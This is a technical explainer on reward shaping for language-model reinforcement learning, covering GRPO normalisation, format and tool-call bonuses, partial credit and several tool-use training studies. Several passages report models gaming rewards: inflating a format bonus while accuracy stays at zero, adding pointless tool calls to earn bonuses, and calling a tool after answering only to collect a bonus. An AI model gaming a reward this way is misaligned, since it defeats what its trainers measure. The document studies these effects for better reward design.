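For a language model, s is the text so far and s′ is the text after the next step. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but language-model training usually sets γ to 1. With γ = 1, an agent that moves in a circle gains no extra reward overall, because it returns to the potential where it started.

Over a whole attempt of T steps, the sum telescopes, because every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

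[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every finished attempt has a potential of 0, the added reward totals −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every policy's expected reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward can guarantee this for every task.

A natural choice of potential is the chance of success from the current text. Suppose this chance is 0.25 at the start of the divisor question and 0.6 once the model has factorised 360. The factorisation then receives a reward of 0.35. The remaining steps receive 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the attempt succeeds and −0.6 if it fails. The totals are 0.75 and −0.25, the same as the success reward minus a baseline of 0.25. The difference is that the factorisation gets credit even in a failed attempt.

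GRPO cannot benefit from potential-based shaping when it sums each attempt's rewards into a single score. The shaping rewards add up to the same total for every attempt at a question, so subtracting the group's mean removes them, and a group in which every attempt failed still produces no update. Potential-based shaping can help only methods that credit steps separately, such as PPO.

A typical format bonus adds, say, 0.1 at the end and is never subtracted later. If a policy succeeds with probability p and uses the right format with probability f, its expected reward is p + 0.1f. A policy that is right 5% of the time and always in format gets 0.15, while one that is right 12% of the time and never in format gets 0.12, so the bonus reverses their order. This particular reversal cannot happen if the verifier accepts only formatted answers. A policy that is always right and always in format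 is best with or without the bonus, so the conflict matters mainly on questions that the model cannot reliably solve. A bonus for calling a tool also lacks the guarantee, because it is never subtracted either.

### A small bonus in a group of wrong answers

Suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, and four of them earn a format bonus of 0.1. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so GRPO gives the formatted attempts an advantage of (0.1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = +1 and the others −1. Right and wrong attempts get the same advantages when a group is evenly split between them. If only one attempt earns the bonus, the mean is 0.0125, the standard deviation is about 0.033, and the formatted attempt gets +2.65, as much as a lone correct answer would.

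| Group of eight | Rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong, no bonus | 1 / 0 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| All wrong, 4 formatted | 0.1 / 0 | +1 / −1 | +0.05 / −0.05 |
| All wrong, 1 formatted | 0.1 / 0 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.0875 / −0.0125 |
| 2 right and formatted, 2 wrong and formatted, 4 wrong and unformatted | 1.1 / 0.1 / 0 | +1.73 / −0.43 / −0.65 | +0.8 / −0.2 / −0.3 |
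| All right, 4 formatted | 1.1 / 1 | +1 / −1 | +0.05 / −0.05 |

As with the score for declining, the size of the bonus cancels out in the all-wrong groups. If k of G attempts earn the bonus, each of them gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k). A bonus of 0.001 would have practically the same effect as one of 0.1, until it became about as small as the constant that training programs add to the standard deviation. (Programs that compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G get 0.94 and 2.47 instead of 1 and 2.65.)

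The bonus has much less influence once the group contains a correct answer. In the fourth row, formatted and unformatted wrong attempts differ by only 0.22, compared with 2 when every attempt is wrong and half are formatted. Normalisation therefore magnifies the bonus most when the model has no successes to learn from. If a question has a success rate of 1%, 92% of its groups contain no correct answer. If the model also uses the right format half the time, whether or not the answer is right, format alone determines the update in nearly all of these groups.

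Without the division, the bonus keeps the weight the trainer gave it, a tenth of the weight of success. This holds when comparing groups within the same batch. If every group in the batch contains only failed attempts, Adam can largely undo the reduction.

If the model cannot solve the questions, the reward can rise while accuracy stays at zero. As the model goes from using the format half the time to always using it, the average reward doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. Then all attempts in each group earn the same score, and learning stops again. A trainer who logs only the total reward could mistake the rise for progress on the task, so it helps to log each term separately.

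Learning the format can still be worthwhile. If the model already finds correct answers but writes them where the verifier cannot parse them, as may have happened in Nie and colleagues' GSM8K runs, a format bonus will raise the measured success rate, and later groups will contain differences in reward that the model can learn from.

### Paying the bonus only for correct attempts

A common safeguard is to *gate* the bonus so that only correct attempts can earn it. A correct, formatted attempt then scores 1.1, any other correct attempt scores 1, and every wrong attempt scores 0. Groups with no correct attempts again produce no update, and a wrong attempt can never outscore a correct one.

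Gating also limits how much accuracy a policy can give up for the bonus while still increasing its expected reward. With an ungated bonus of 0.1, it can give up almost 10 percentage points, for example by falling from 50% to just above 40%. On a question with a success rate below 10%, it could stop succeeding altogether and still gain. With a gated bonus, the expected reward is p × (1 + 0.1f), where f is now the share of correct attempts in the right format. A policy that starts at 50% can then gain only if its accuracy stays above about 45.5%, and one that never succeeds gets no reward.

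However, gating does not remove the magnification when every attempt is correct. In the last row of the table, four correct attempts get an advantage of −1 for lacking the bonus, the same as wrong attempts in an evenly split group. If only one correct attempt lacks the bonus, it gets −2.65. On easy questions, a gated bonus can therefore penalise correct answers as strongly as the success reward penalises mistakes, unless the trainer omits the division by the standard deviation.

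The gate also removes any help the bonus could have provided in groups where every answer fails. It suits a bonus for a quality the trainer wants in correct answers, such as brevity, but not a bonus meant to get learning started.

### When partial credit competes with full success

Partial credit can hold up learning even without normalisation. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy trained on the exact average gradient. When outputs share no features, the logit of output y grows at the rate

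π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where V is the policy's current expected reward. In one of their simulations, the best output has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 0.05. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad outputs with a reward of −1 share the rest. V starts at 0, so the best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The mediocre output pulls ahead, and the best output at first *loses* probability.

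If the mediocre output instead has a less accurate reward of −1, V starts at −0.9. The best output's logit then grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and the mediocre one's falls, so the best output gains probability from the start and learning is faster.

Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit can delay success for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough. Their guarantee is weaker for the ratio between the training times with and without partial credit. By their bounds, this ratio grows at least as fast as the thirteenth root of 1/π, where π is the best output's initial probability. Making the best output a million times rarer therefore guarantees only about a threefold increase in the ratio, but the actual increase may be larger.

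The result also depends on whether the two outputs share features. If they do, an update that makes the mediocre output more likely can also make the best one more likely, so partial credit need not hinder learning of the best one. When the overlap is strong enough, giving the mediocre output a low reward can even prevent the policy from ever converging to the best one. This is similar to the earlier problem of penalising wrong attempts that share many steps with right ones.

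Shang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that all included the same two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. The binary reward was 1 for following both instructions and 0 otherwise, while partial credit gave 0.5 for each instruction followed. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit. With the binary reward, it learned both in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. The binary reward is therefore clearly better if only full success matters, but if each instruction is worth half, models trained with either reward score about 0.5 on average.

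The advantages within a group help explain the difference. Each group had 96 attempts. Suppose one attempt follows both instructions, 47 follow only the easier one and 48 follow neither. Under the binary reward, the full success gets an advantage of +9.75 and every other attempt gets −0.10. With partial credit, the full success gets +2.86, each partial success gets +0.94 and each of the rest gets −0.98, so the combined advantage of the 47 partial successes is about fifteen times that of the full success.

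With other pairs of instructions, partial credit did help. The model learned both instructions quickly, even though it was much more likely to follow one than the other at the start. With the binary reward, the model sometimes learned neither. This often happened when it almost never followed both instructions before training. Shang and colleagues also cite Sun and colleagues (2026), who found that for models with initial success rates near zero, starting with partial credit and then switching to a binary reward worked better than using the binary reward throughout.

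When the model initially followed both instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues chose pairs that illustrate these outcomes, so the experiments do not show how common each outcome is.

### Finer scores for tool calls

Tool calls are a natural case for partial credit because a call has several parts that can be right or wrong separately. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give a format reward of 0 or 1 and add a correctness reward between −3 and 3:

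R = 6 × (points earned / points possible) − 3

A call to a weather tool with a city and a date can earn up to four points: one for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and one for each of the two values. A call with only the date wrong earns three points, which gives a correctness reward of 1.5. A call with only the tool's name right gets a reward of −1.5.

Qian and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 4,000 examples, with four attempts per example, and tested several changes to the reward. The table gives overall accuracy (%) on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool calls.

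| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Correctness between −1 and 1 | 39.5 | 51.8 | 42.5 |
| Abrupt shift from format to correctness | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.3 |
| Gradual shift from format to correctness | 45.7 | 53.8 | 46.9 |
| All-or-nothing correctness | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |
| Added reward for longer reasoning | 33.2 | 48.9 | 45.0 |

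Reducing the range of the correctness reward gives the format reward more relative weight, and accuracy fell on all three models, though only slightly on two. The gradual shift starts with equal ranges and gives correctness more weight as training proceeds. It did better than the original on two models and slightly worse on the third. Each setting has only one score, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

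All-or-nothing correctness did worse than partial credit on every model. One reason may be that it produces more ties. At a success rate of 10%, 66% of groups of four contain no fully correct call. In those groups, the format reward alone determines the advantages, whatever its weight, and once every attempt has the right format there is no update. Partial credit may also conflict less with full success here than in Shang and colleagues' experiment, since choosing the right tool is part of writing the right call.

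The overall scores do not show how the reward changes affected when the smallest model calls tools. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy at recognising that none of the available tools was relevant fell from 56.4% to 12.2% with all-or-nothing correctness, and to 16.4% with the reduced correctness range. Its accuracy on one of the benchmark's main tests of the calls themselves stayed within two percentage points of the original under both changes. For Llama, the all-or-nothing reward instead lowered accuracy on that test from 74.4% to 52.0% and hardly changed recognition of irrelevant tools.

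The length term gave a reward of up to 1 for reasoning of 512 tokens or more. Reasoning generally became longer during training, especially in the Qwen models, but both Qwen models became less accurate. Llama's accuracy rose by less than a point.

### Partial credit for programs

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found no benefit from partial credit in competitive programming, where a program must be both correct and fast enough for large inputs. They first trained separate models with binary rewards that required a program to pass all tests up to a given input size. On hard problems, models trained with stricter rewards wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved stayed nearly the same, so the models lay along a trade-off curve between the two kinds of failure.

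The shaped reward had six levels above zero. A program earned 1/6 for passing all tests with inputs of up to 100 characters and another 1/6 for each larger size limit it met, up to the full set of tests. The shaped reward is therefore the average of the six binary rewards, one for each level. A second version replaced the levels with a continuous score based on the smallest input on which the program failed.

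With a 32-billion-parameter model, the six-level reward gave a smoother training signal but did not improve the final solve rate. Both versions ended on the same trade-off curve as the binary rewards, and the continuous version did slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the magnification described above cannot explain the result.

Zheng and colleagues analyse a simplified objective with a KL penalty. Its best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for a program with reward R by e^(R/β), up to rescaling. The shaped reward is the average of the six binary rewards, so its best policy is the rescaled geometric mean of their six best policies and combines what those rewards already favour. They note that this does not prove the shaped policy must lie on the curve, and their actual training had no KL penalty.

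The experiment also does not show whether partial credit helps when success is too rare for learning to begin. Binary rewards already worked here, and a baseline model trained without shaping solved about 29% of the hard test problems in a single attempt. Partial credit can help most when no program in a group is fully correct but the programs pass different numbers of tests.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that partial credit did not help because it does not show why a program failed. They therefore also trained the model to repair failed programs, using prompts that contained the failed code and a summary of its test results. A control run used the same number of extra attempts without this information. On hard problems, the model's success rate at repairs was 17.9%, compared with 14.2% for the control. The two models solved the original hard problems from scratch at almost equal rates, 30.9%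 and 30.8%.

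## How the reward decides whether a model calls a tool

A binary success reward makes tool calls more common when attempts with a call succeed more often than attempts without one, and less common when they succeed less often. These success rates depend on the model's skill at the time of the update, so training can teach the model to stop calling a tool that it has not yet learned to use well. Trainers can add a bonus or penalty for each call to change how often the model calls the tool, but the effect is sometimes much larger than they intended.

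### The choice as a single logit

Suppose the model decides once per attempt whether to call a tool. It calls with probability u, and it succeeds with probability p₁ after a call and p₀ without one. Under {1, 0} rewards, its expected reward is

u × p₁ + (1 − u) × p₀

If a logit z sets u = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in the earlier one-logit model, the average push on z is

u(1 − u) × (p₁ − p₀)

The direction of the push depends only on the difference between the current success rates with and without the tool, but its size also depends on u, the fraction of attempts in which the model calls the tool. If the tool raises success from 40% to 70%, the push is 0.075 when the model calls it in half of attempts but only 0.006 when it calls it in 2%. A model that rarely calls the tool is therefore slow to start calling it more, even after the tool has become useful.

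The formula describes one question, or many questions that share the same logit. Suppose the tool raises success from 60% to 90% on half of the questions and lowers it from 90% to 50% on the other half. Always calling the tool gives 70% on average and never calling it gives 75%, so a model that cannot tell the two kinds of question apart learns not to call. If it could, it could reach 90% by calling the tool only on the first half.

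### Losing a tool before learning to use it

Suppose an untrained model succeeds in 40% of its attempts when it reasons in text but only 20% when it writes a program, because many of its programs contain errors. With practice, it could reach 70% with programs. At u = 0.5, the push on z is 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.05. The model therefore calls the tool less often and gets less practice at writing good programs.

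Whether the model stops calling the tool depends on how fast its skill with the tool grows compared with how fast its calling rate changes. Let a second logit w set the success rate with the tool, p₁ = 0.7/(1 + e^(−w)), and keep p₀ at 0.4. The average push on w is u × p₁ × (1 − p₁/0.7), so it is proportional to the calling rate u. The table shows how far tool use falls from 50% before p₁ catches up with p₀.

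| Step size for the choice, relative to the skill | Tool use when p₁ reaches 40% | Groups of eight with at least one call |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40% | 98% |
| 3 times as large | 18% | 79% |
| 10 times as large | 0.12% | 1% |

With equal step sizes, the model keeps calling the tool, and its calls become more frequent again once p₁ passes 40%. If the choice to call changes ten times as fast, the model almost stops calling before the tool becomes worthwhile. The average update would eventually restore the calls, but 99% of groups would contain none to learn from, so a real training run would probably end first. The choice may well change faster, because it takes only a few tokens, while writing working programs draws on many skills. If the model also improves without the tool, p₀ rises, and p₁ must rise further before the tool is worthwhile.

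### A charge for each call

Trainers may want to discourage tool calls that take time or money. For example, a model might succeed 60% of the time with a tool and 55% without it, while each call reduces the reward by 0.08.

| Rewards for success and failure | Gain in success reward from calling | Gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 0} | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| {0, −1} | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| {1, −1} | 0.10 | +0.02 |

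The best policy never calls the tool under {1, 0} or {0, −1} but always calls it under {1, −1}, because the gap between the rewards for success and failure is twice as large while the penalty for a call stays the same. In general, with a reward of a for success and c for failure, calling the tool increases the expected reward if it raises the success rate by more than the penalty divided by (a − c). In this example, the threshold is 8 percentage points under {1, 0} and 4 under {1, −1}.

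The three reward schemes have the same optimal policy when only success counts, but {1, 0} and {1, −1} are no longer equivalent once a penalty for calling a tool is added. Switching from {1, 0} to {1, −1} doubles the reward gap between success and failure but leaves the penalty unchanged. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't restore the equivalence, because it would cancel the doubling only if the whole reward doubled. When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO also magnifies the penalty, as it does other small reward terms.

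A bonus for calling a tool moves the threshold the other way. The model can then gain reward while losing some accuracy, as it can with a format bonus, but it loses less accuracy if only correct attempts earn the bonus.

### How sampling affects the current habit

Two reward schemes that change z by the same amount on average can still affect the model's current habit differently in a typical batch. Suppose the model calls the tool in 90% of attempts and succeeds half the time whether it calls or not, so the average change in z is zero. Without a baseline, {1, 0} rewards raise z by 0.1η after each success with a call and lower it by 0.9η after each success without one.

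In 43% of batches of eight, every attempt calls the tool. Such a batch contains four successes on average, which raise z by 0.4η and make the model more likely to call the tool. Under {0, −1} rewards, the same batch contains four failures on average, which lower z by 0.4η. Attempts without a call are less common but change z by more in the opposite direction, so the average change is zero under both reward schemes.

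Success-only rewards therefore reinforce whichever choice the model makes most often until a success with the other choice corrects this, while penalties weaken the more frequent choice until a failure with the other one corrects it. Committal and non-committal baselines in bandits differ in the same way. The corrections are rare, so they may come too late to prevent a consistent bias unless the update steps are small and the run is long.

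Subtracting the group's mean reward removes this effect from groups where all attempts make the same choice. If all eight attempts call the tool, their advantages sum to zero and their pushes on z cancel. Only groups with both choices can then change how often the model calls the tool. About 99% of groups of eight contain both choices when the model calls the tool in half of its attempts, but only 15% do when it calls the tool in 2% of them.

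### Rewarding completed work, efficiency or both

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained models on jobs that consist of several sub-tasks, with a set of tools for solving them. If a job has n sub-tasks and the model solves k of them with c calls, its *recall* is k/n and its *precision* is k/c. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

2k / (n + c)

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The table compares the possible rewards for a job with four sub-tasks.

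| Sub-tasks solved | Calls | Recall | Precision | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A reward for recall alone doesn't penalize extra calls, so any call that might solve another sub-task raises the expected reward. A reward for precision alone gives full marks to a model that solves the easiest sub-task with one call and stops. Under the combined reward, another call raises the expected reward if its chance of solving a further sub-task is greater than k/(n + c), where k is the number of sub-tasks solved so far, n is the total number of sub-tasks and c is the number of calls made. This threshold is half the current reward. After three successful calls on a job with four sub-tasks, it is 3/7, or about 43%.

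Tian and colleagues trained with each of the three rewards and kept everything else the same. With recall alone, the number of turns per attempt rose very quickly, and training collapsed as the attempts became longer. With precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply, and training collapsed later. The combined reward kept the number of turns steady and training stable.

Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy on a multi-turn function-calling benchmark, with little change in the number of steps. The 14B model's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.1%, while its average number of steps per sub-task went from 3.1 to 3.2. The 32B model's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 64.3%, and its average stayed at 3.1 steps.

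The precision term also depends on which tools the model can choose from. Tian and colleagues added irrelevant tools to each job, some similar to the right ones and others very different. Performance was worst without these extra tools, because the model never had to reject a plausible but wrong one.

Recall alone and precision alone are extreme cases, since a recall reward does not penalize calls and a precision reward gives no credit for completing the job. The training data also exclude jobs whose intermediate steps do not need a tool. The experiment therefore shows how a reward can affect the number of calls, but gives less evidence about whether a model learns to answer without tools when it can.

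### Small models that avoid risky calls

Small models often make calls that fail, and a success reward can then lead them to stop using a useful tool. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) found that 31.6% of the calls by Qwen3-8B were invalid, compared with 1.7% for its larger teacher model, Qwen3-235B. The small model's accuracy was 73.2% when it made no invalid calls and 43.4% when it made any, while the teacher's accuracy fell by only half a point. Some of the small model's drop may come from harder questions producing more invalid calls, but the model also recovered poorly from errors.

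In one example, the model reached the correct answer with three tool calls, made two unnecessary and faulty calls to check it, and then gave the wrong answer. Before training, the model called tools more often than the teacher but solved fewer problems.

Choi and colleagues then used GRPO to train small Qwen models on mathematics, with tools that run in a Python sandbox. Rewarded only for a correct final answer, the models increasingly avoided the tools. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests still rose from 21.3% to 26.1%, even though the model did not learn to use the tools well.

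The full MENTOR reward gives correctness a weight of 0.7 and adds two terms. The first, with a weight of 0.3, rewards the model for using the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order and any number of times. The second, with a weight of 0.1, rewards it if every call runs without an error. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores (%) with different combinations of reward terms. The retrieval tests require tools that were not in the model's training.

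| Reward terms | Mathematics | Function calling | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 25.9 | 30.7 | 18.2 |
| Correctness, valid calls | 26.7 | 30.6 | 8.6 |
| Teacher's tools, valid calls | 24.6 | 26.9 | 14.0 |
| Correctness, strict match with the teacher | 26.4 | 29.9 | 15.6 |
| Correctness, strict match, valid calls | 26.8 | 30.5 | 18.2 |
| Correctness, teacher's tools, valid calls | 28.0 | 31.5 | 21.1 |

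The model also drifted towards avoiding tools when the reward combined correctness and valid calls, and its retrieval score fell by more than half. A possible reason is that the formula automatically gives the reward for valid calls to an attempt with no calls, since it contains no invalid ones. The term therefore penalizes risky calls. If each call independently has a 31.6% chance of failing, an attempt with five calls has an 85% chance of losing this reward, which at a weight of 0.1 is an expected penalty of 0.085.

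Rewarding the model for choosing the same tools as the teacher offset this incentive to avoid calls and led to high tool use. Rewarding a strict match with the teacher's sequence of calls also encouraged tool use, but the number of invalid calls kept growing. A term that discourages invalid calls can therefore help or harm, depending on whether another term makes calling tools worthwhile.

The form of the teacher term mattered less. Choi and colleagues tried five versions, which differed in whether they considered the order of calls, the number of calls or partial overlap with the teacher's tools. All five led to similarly high tool use and fewer invalid calls than the strict match, and mathematics scores stayed between 27.0% and 28.0%. Changing the term's weight from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered scores by at most about a point. Choi and colleagues trained each version only once, so these small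 differences could be due to chance.

### Collapse without a bonus, saturation with one

A model that already knows how to use a tool can also stop using it. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started from Mini-o3, a 7B vision model that can zoom in on parts of an image. They trained it on 1,200 questions about spatial relationships, such as which object a person is facing, and tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 such questions. Zooming in can help with small objects, but many of the questions can be answered from the whole image.

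They compared a binary success reward with the bonus from DeepEyes, another visual agent. The bonus adds a fixed amount to the reward if an attempt is correct and contains at least one tool call. They also tried banning the tool, and adding an entropy term that takes effect when the model's entropy falls below a target. Tool use in the table is the share of attempts with at least one call.

| Training | Tool use, start to end | Accuracy |
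|---|---|---|
| Success reward | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Success reward, tool banned | 0% throughout | 58.1% |
| Success reward with DeepEyes bonus | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Success reward with entropy term | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy term, tool banned | 0% throughout | 57.8% |

The untrained model scored 54.5%. With the success reward alone, tool use fell almost to zero within 80 steps while accuracy rose. The DeepEyes bonus completely reversed the drop in tool use but added only 0.7 points of accuracy. That difference is too small to rely on because a language model graded the answers, and people who checked 128 answers from each run disagreed with its grades on 2.3% from the success-reward run and 6.3% from the bonus run.

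The bonus more clearly reduced accuracy on CV-Bench-3D, a separate test of depth perception, where the model scored 74.5% with the bonus, 76.7% with the success reward alone and 77.6% before training. The extra calls also added little new information. Partway through training, the model with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often per question as the one without it, but the regions it chose overlapped just as much.

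Longer attempts do not fully explain the fall in tool use under the success reward. Kim and colleagues left attempts that exceeded the turn limit out of the update, so these did not count as failures. They also averaged the loss over tokens to reduce any preference for short attempts. Tool use may also have fallen because attempts with a call succeeded less often at first. Separate success rates for attempts with and without the tool would test this explanation and show whether 2% is too little tool use, which the overall rate alone cannot establish.

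A more careful bonus also led to near-constant tool use. The reward from Pixel Reasoner, another visual agent, pays for calls only while tool use on a question is below a target H:

R = success + α × max(H − share of attempts with a call, 0) × [1 if this attempt calls] + β × min(N − number of calls, 0)

The last term penalizes calls beyond a limit of N. With a target of 30%, for example, calls would add an extra 0.2α to the reward when 10% of attempts contain one, and nothing extra once 30% do. Yet tool use reached nearly 100% within 20 training steps, and accuracy again improved only slightly.

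The formula may explain this, because the bonus disappears above the target but nothing then reduces tool use. A few large updates could raise tool use above the target, and once every attempt in a group calls the tool, comparing them gives no information about whether to call it. The penalty doesn't correct this because it applies only to attempts with more than N calls.

The entropy term gave the best accuracy, although the model had almost stopped using the tool by the end. Kim and colleagues suggest that early calls act as scaffolding, in that zooming in on varied regions during training teaches the model something it can later apply without the tool. This is supported by the fact that the entropy term brought no benefit when they banned the tool, and that using the term for only the first 60 steps still gave 62.5%. The runs without the entropy term support this explanation less, because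 banning the tool in those runs lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points.

The same pattern of tool use appeared in training on a larger spatial dataset, and with a different model that had several visual tools and answered medical questions. On the medical questions, accuracy was 46.3% with the success reward, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term.

### Training the skill before rewarding the answer

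Another way to keep a model using a useful tool is to raise p₁ before training with the success reward. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tools for zooming, rotating, flipping and drawing on images. Apart from a format reward in both stages, their method, ToolsRL, first rewards only correct tool use, such as zooming in on the right region or turning a rotated page upright. After 200 steps, it switches to a reward for the final answer, and the model is free to call tools or not.

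The tool reward in the first stage has two parts. The *global* part scores the best result anywhere in the attempt, which encourages the model to explore. The *answer-conditioned* part scores only the image the model names in its answer, so the model must also recognise which call worked.

The table gives scores (%) on rotated or flipped documents, shrunken infographics, a visual search test, high-resolution images and tables.

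| Training | Documents | Infographics | Visual search | High resolution | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 50.9 | 28.4 | 83.8 | 66.2 |
| Answer reward | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 92.2 | 70.6 |
| Answer reward and bonus for calling | 71.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 84.3 | 68.3 |
| Answer and tool rewards together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 87.8 | 70.5 |
| Global tool reward, then answer | 60.3 | 58.4 | 43.4 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
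| Answer-conditioned tool reward, then answer | 65.4 | 61.4 | 39.7 | 90.1 | 68.8 |
| Both tool rewards, then answer | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 91.2 | 70.2 |

With the answer reward alone, the model often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image. The bonus for tool calls, which follows DeepEyes, made calls more frequent, but many were redundant. The model often gave its answer before calling a tool, so the call could earn the bonus without affecting the answer. The bonus raised the score by 8.5 points on rotated documents, where rotating the page is obviously useful, but lowered it by 7.9 points on high-resolution images.

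Using the answer and tool rewards together did worse than using the answer reward alone on all five tests. Dong and colleagues report that the model often reverted to reasoning in text. The two-stage version avoids comparing a skilled way of answering with an unskilled one early in training. But each stage lasted 200 steps, so the two-stage models may have had more training. Extra training alone cannot explain the result, because on documents, two-stage training with only one of the tool rewards scored close to the answer reward alone and well below the full method.

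The call counts in another set of comparisons show that more calls can go with better or worse results:

| Change in the first stage | Test | Calls per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller penalty for zooming in on too large an area | Visual search | 2.13 to 3.20 | 42.9 to 46.3 |
| No upright images among the rotation and flip exercises | Documents | 6.98 to 4.26 | 67.1 to 79.4 |
| Graded instead of all-or-nothing reward for drawing | Charts | 2.43 to 2.65 | 37.9 to 39.1 |

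On visual search, the original penalty made the model too cautious about zooming. On documents, because some images were already upright, the model could often pick the original image as the right one without learning to correct its orientation, and it later made many unhelpful calls. Applying the same penalty or bonus to every call would push the number of calls in the same direction on both tests.

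### A per-call bonus with a small effect

Tool use does not always run to an extreme when the reward favours it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentMath*, trained models to solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter, using a bonus that grows with the number of calls. A correct attempt with N calls earns

1 + min(1, 0.1 + 0.01 × N)

if N is at least 1. A correct attempt without code earns 1, and a wrong attempt earns 0. Since the bonus keeps growing up to 90 calls, a model could profit by adding pointless calls to a correct solution. With 27 calls the attempt earns 1.37, and with 90 it earns 2.

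The 8B model did not exploit this much. During reinforcement learning, its average number of calls per problem rose only from 27 to 31, even though Luo and colleagues raised the limit from 48 to 96. Average length also grew, from 24,000 to 30,000 tokens, so calls per thousand tokens fell slightly, from about 1.1 to 1.0. Use of code rose more clearly, from 70% to 95%. Accuracy increased from 78.4% to 89.8% on AIME 2024 and from 72.2% to 84.7% on AIME 2025.

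The way GRPO computes advantages may explain why the bonus would affect whether a model uses code more than how many calls it makes. Suppose a group of eight attempts has four wrong and four correct. If two of the correct attempts make 27 calls and the other two make none, their advantages are +1.28 and +0.67, so using code adds 0.61. If the two pairs make 37 and 27 calls instead, their advantages are +1.07 and +0.93, so the ten extra calls add only 0.14.

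If all eight attempts in a group are correct and split evenly, either difference in calls would produce a gap of 2. Luo and colleagues filter out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which prevents this magnification. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on about 316,000 solutions, mostly worked examples of code use, so it did not have to discover a useful way to call the interpreter.

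The bonus may still have contributed to the increase in code use, but a model improving at programming would also use more code under an ordinary success reward. Training the same model without the 0.01 per call, and then without any of the bonus, would separate these effects.

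## Rewards designed for selective tool use

To judge whether an average of 31 tool calls per problem is too many, too few or about right, a researcher has to estimate how well the model would do with fewer calls or none. *Tool overuse* means calling a tool when it helps too little to justify the call, and *tool underuse* means not calling a tool when it would help enough. The same model can overuse tools on some questions and underuse them on others.

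### Deciding that a call was unnecessary

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt each GSM8K question eight times without tools. They called a question simple for a model if the model answered it correctly in at least half of its attempts, and complex otherwise. They then gave the models a Python interpreter and let them choose whether to use it. Each accuracy cell below gives the percentage of correct answers without the tool, then with it available.

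| Models | Accuracy, simple | Calls, simple | Accuracy, complex | Calls, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial or large models | 93.2 / 86.4 | 0.53 | 16.4 / 46.0 | 0.58 |
| Four trained to use tools | 93.2 / 89.9 | 1.42 | 18.3 / 29.1 | 1.57 |
| Six open models | 95.8 / 81.3 | 0.86 | 14.1 / 15.6 | 0.93 |

The models called the tool nearly as often on simple questions as on complex ones, and using it on simple questions lowered their accuracy. Two Llama models account for most of the drop among the open models, which suggests that these two used the tool badly as well as too often.

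The comparison is somewhat biased because the same eight attempts are used both to sort the questions and to provide the no-tool scores. A question with a true success rate of 50% scores 61% on average if it is classed as simple and 31% if it is classed as complex. Even if the tool had no effect, it would therefore seem to lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second. The bias is small for questions that a model almost always solves.

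Unnecessary calls are easier to recognise when every available tool is irrelevant. In a test of this kind, the top models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time, and the open models did so 62.5% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts without tools at each question from GSM8K and two AIME competitions. They sorted the questions into 11 groups by the share of correct attempts, then ran eight attempts with tools at each question. Tool calls did not become less frequent as this share rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions that it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, but often made none on questions that it solved less than 20% of the time. The tool helped it most on questions that it solved 20% to 40% of the time without tools, and hurt its performance on those that it solved more than about 80% of the time.

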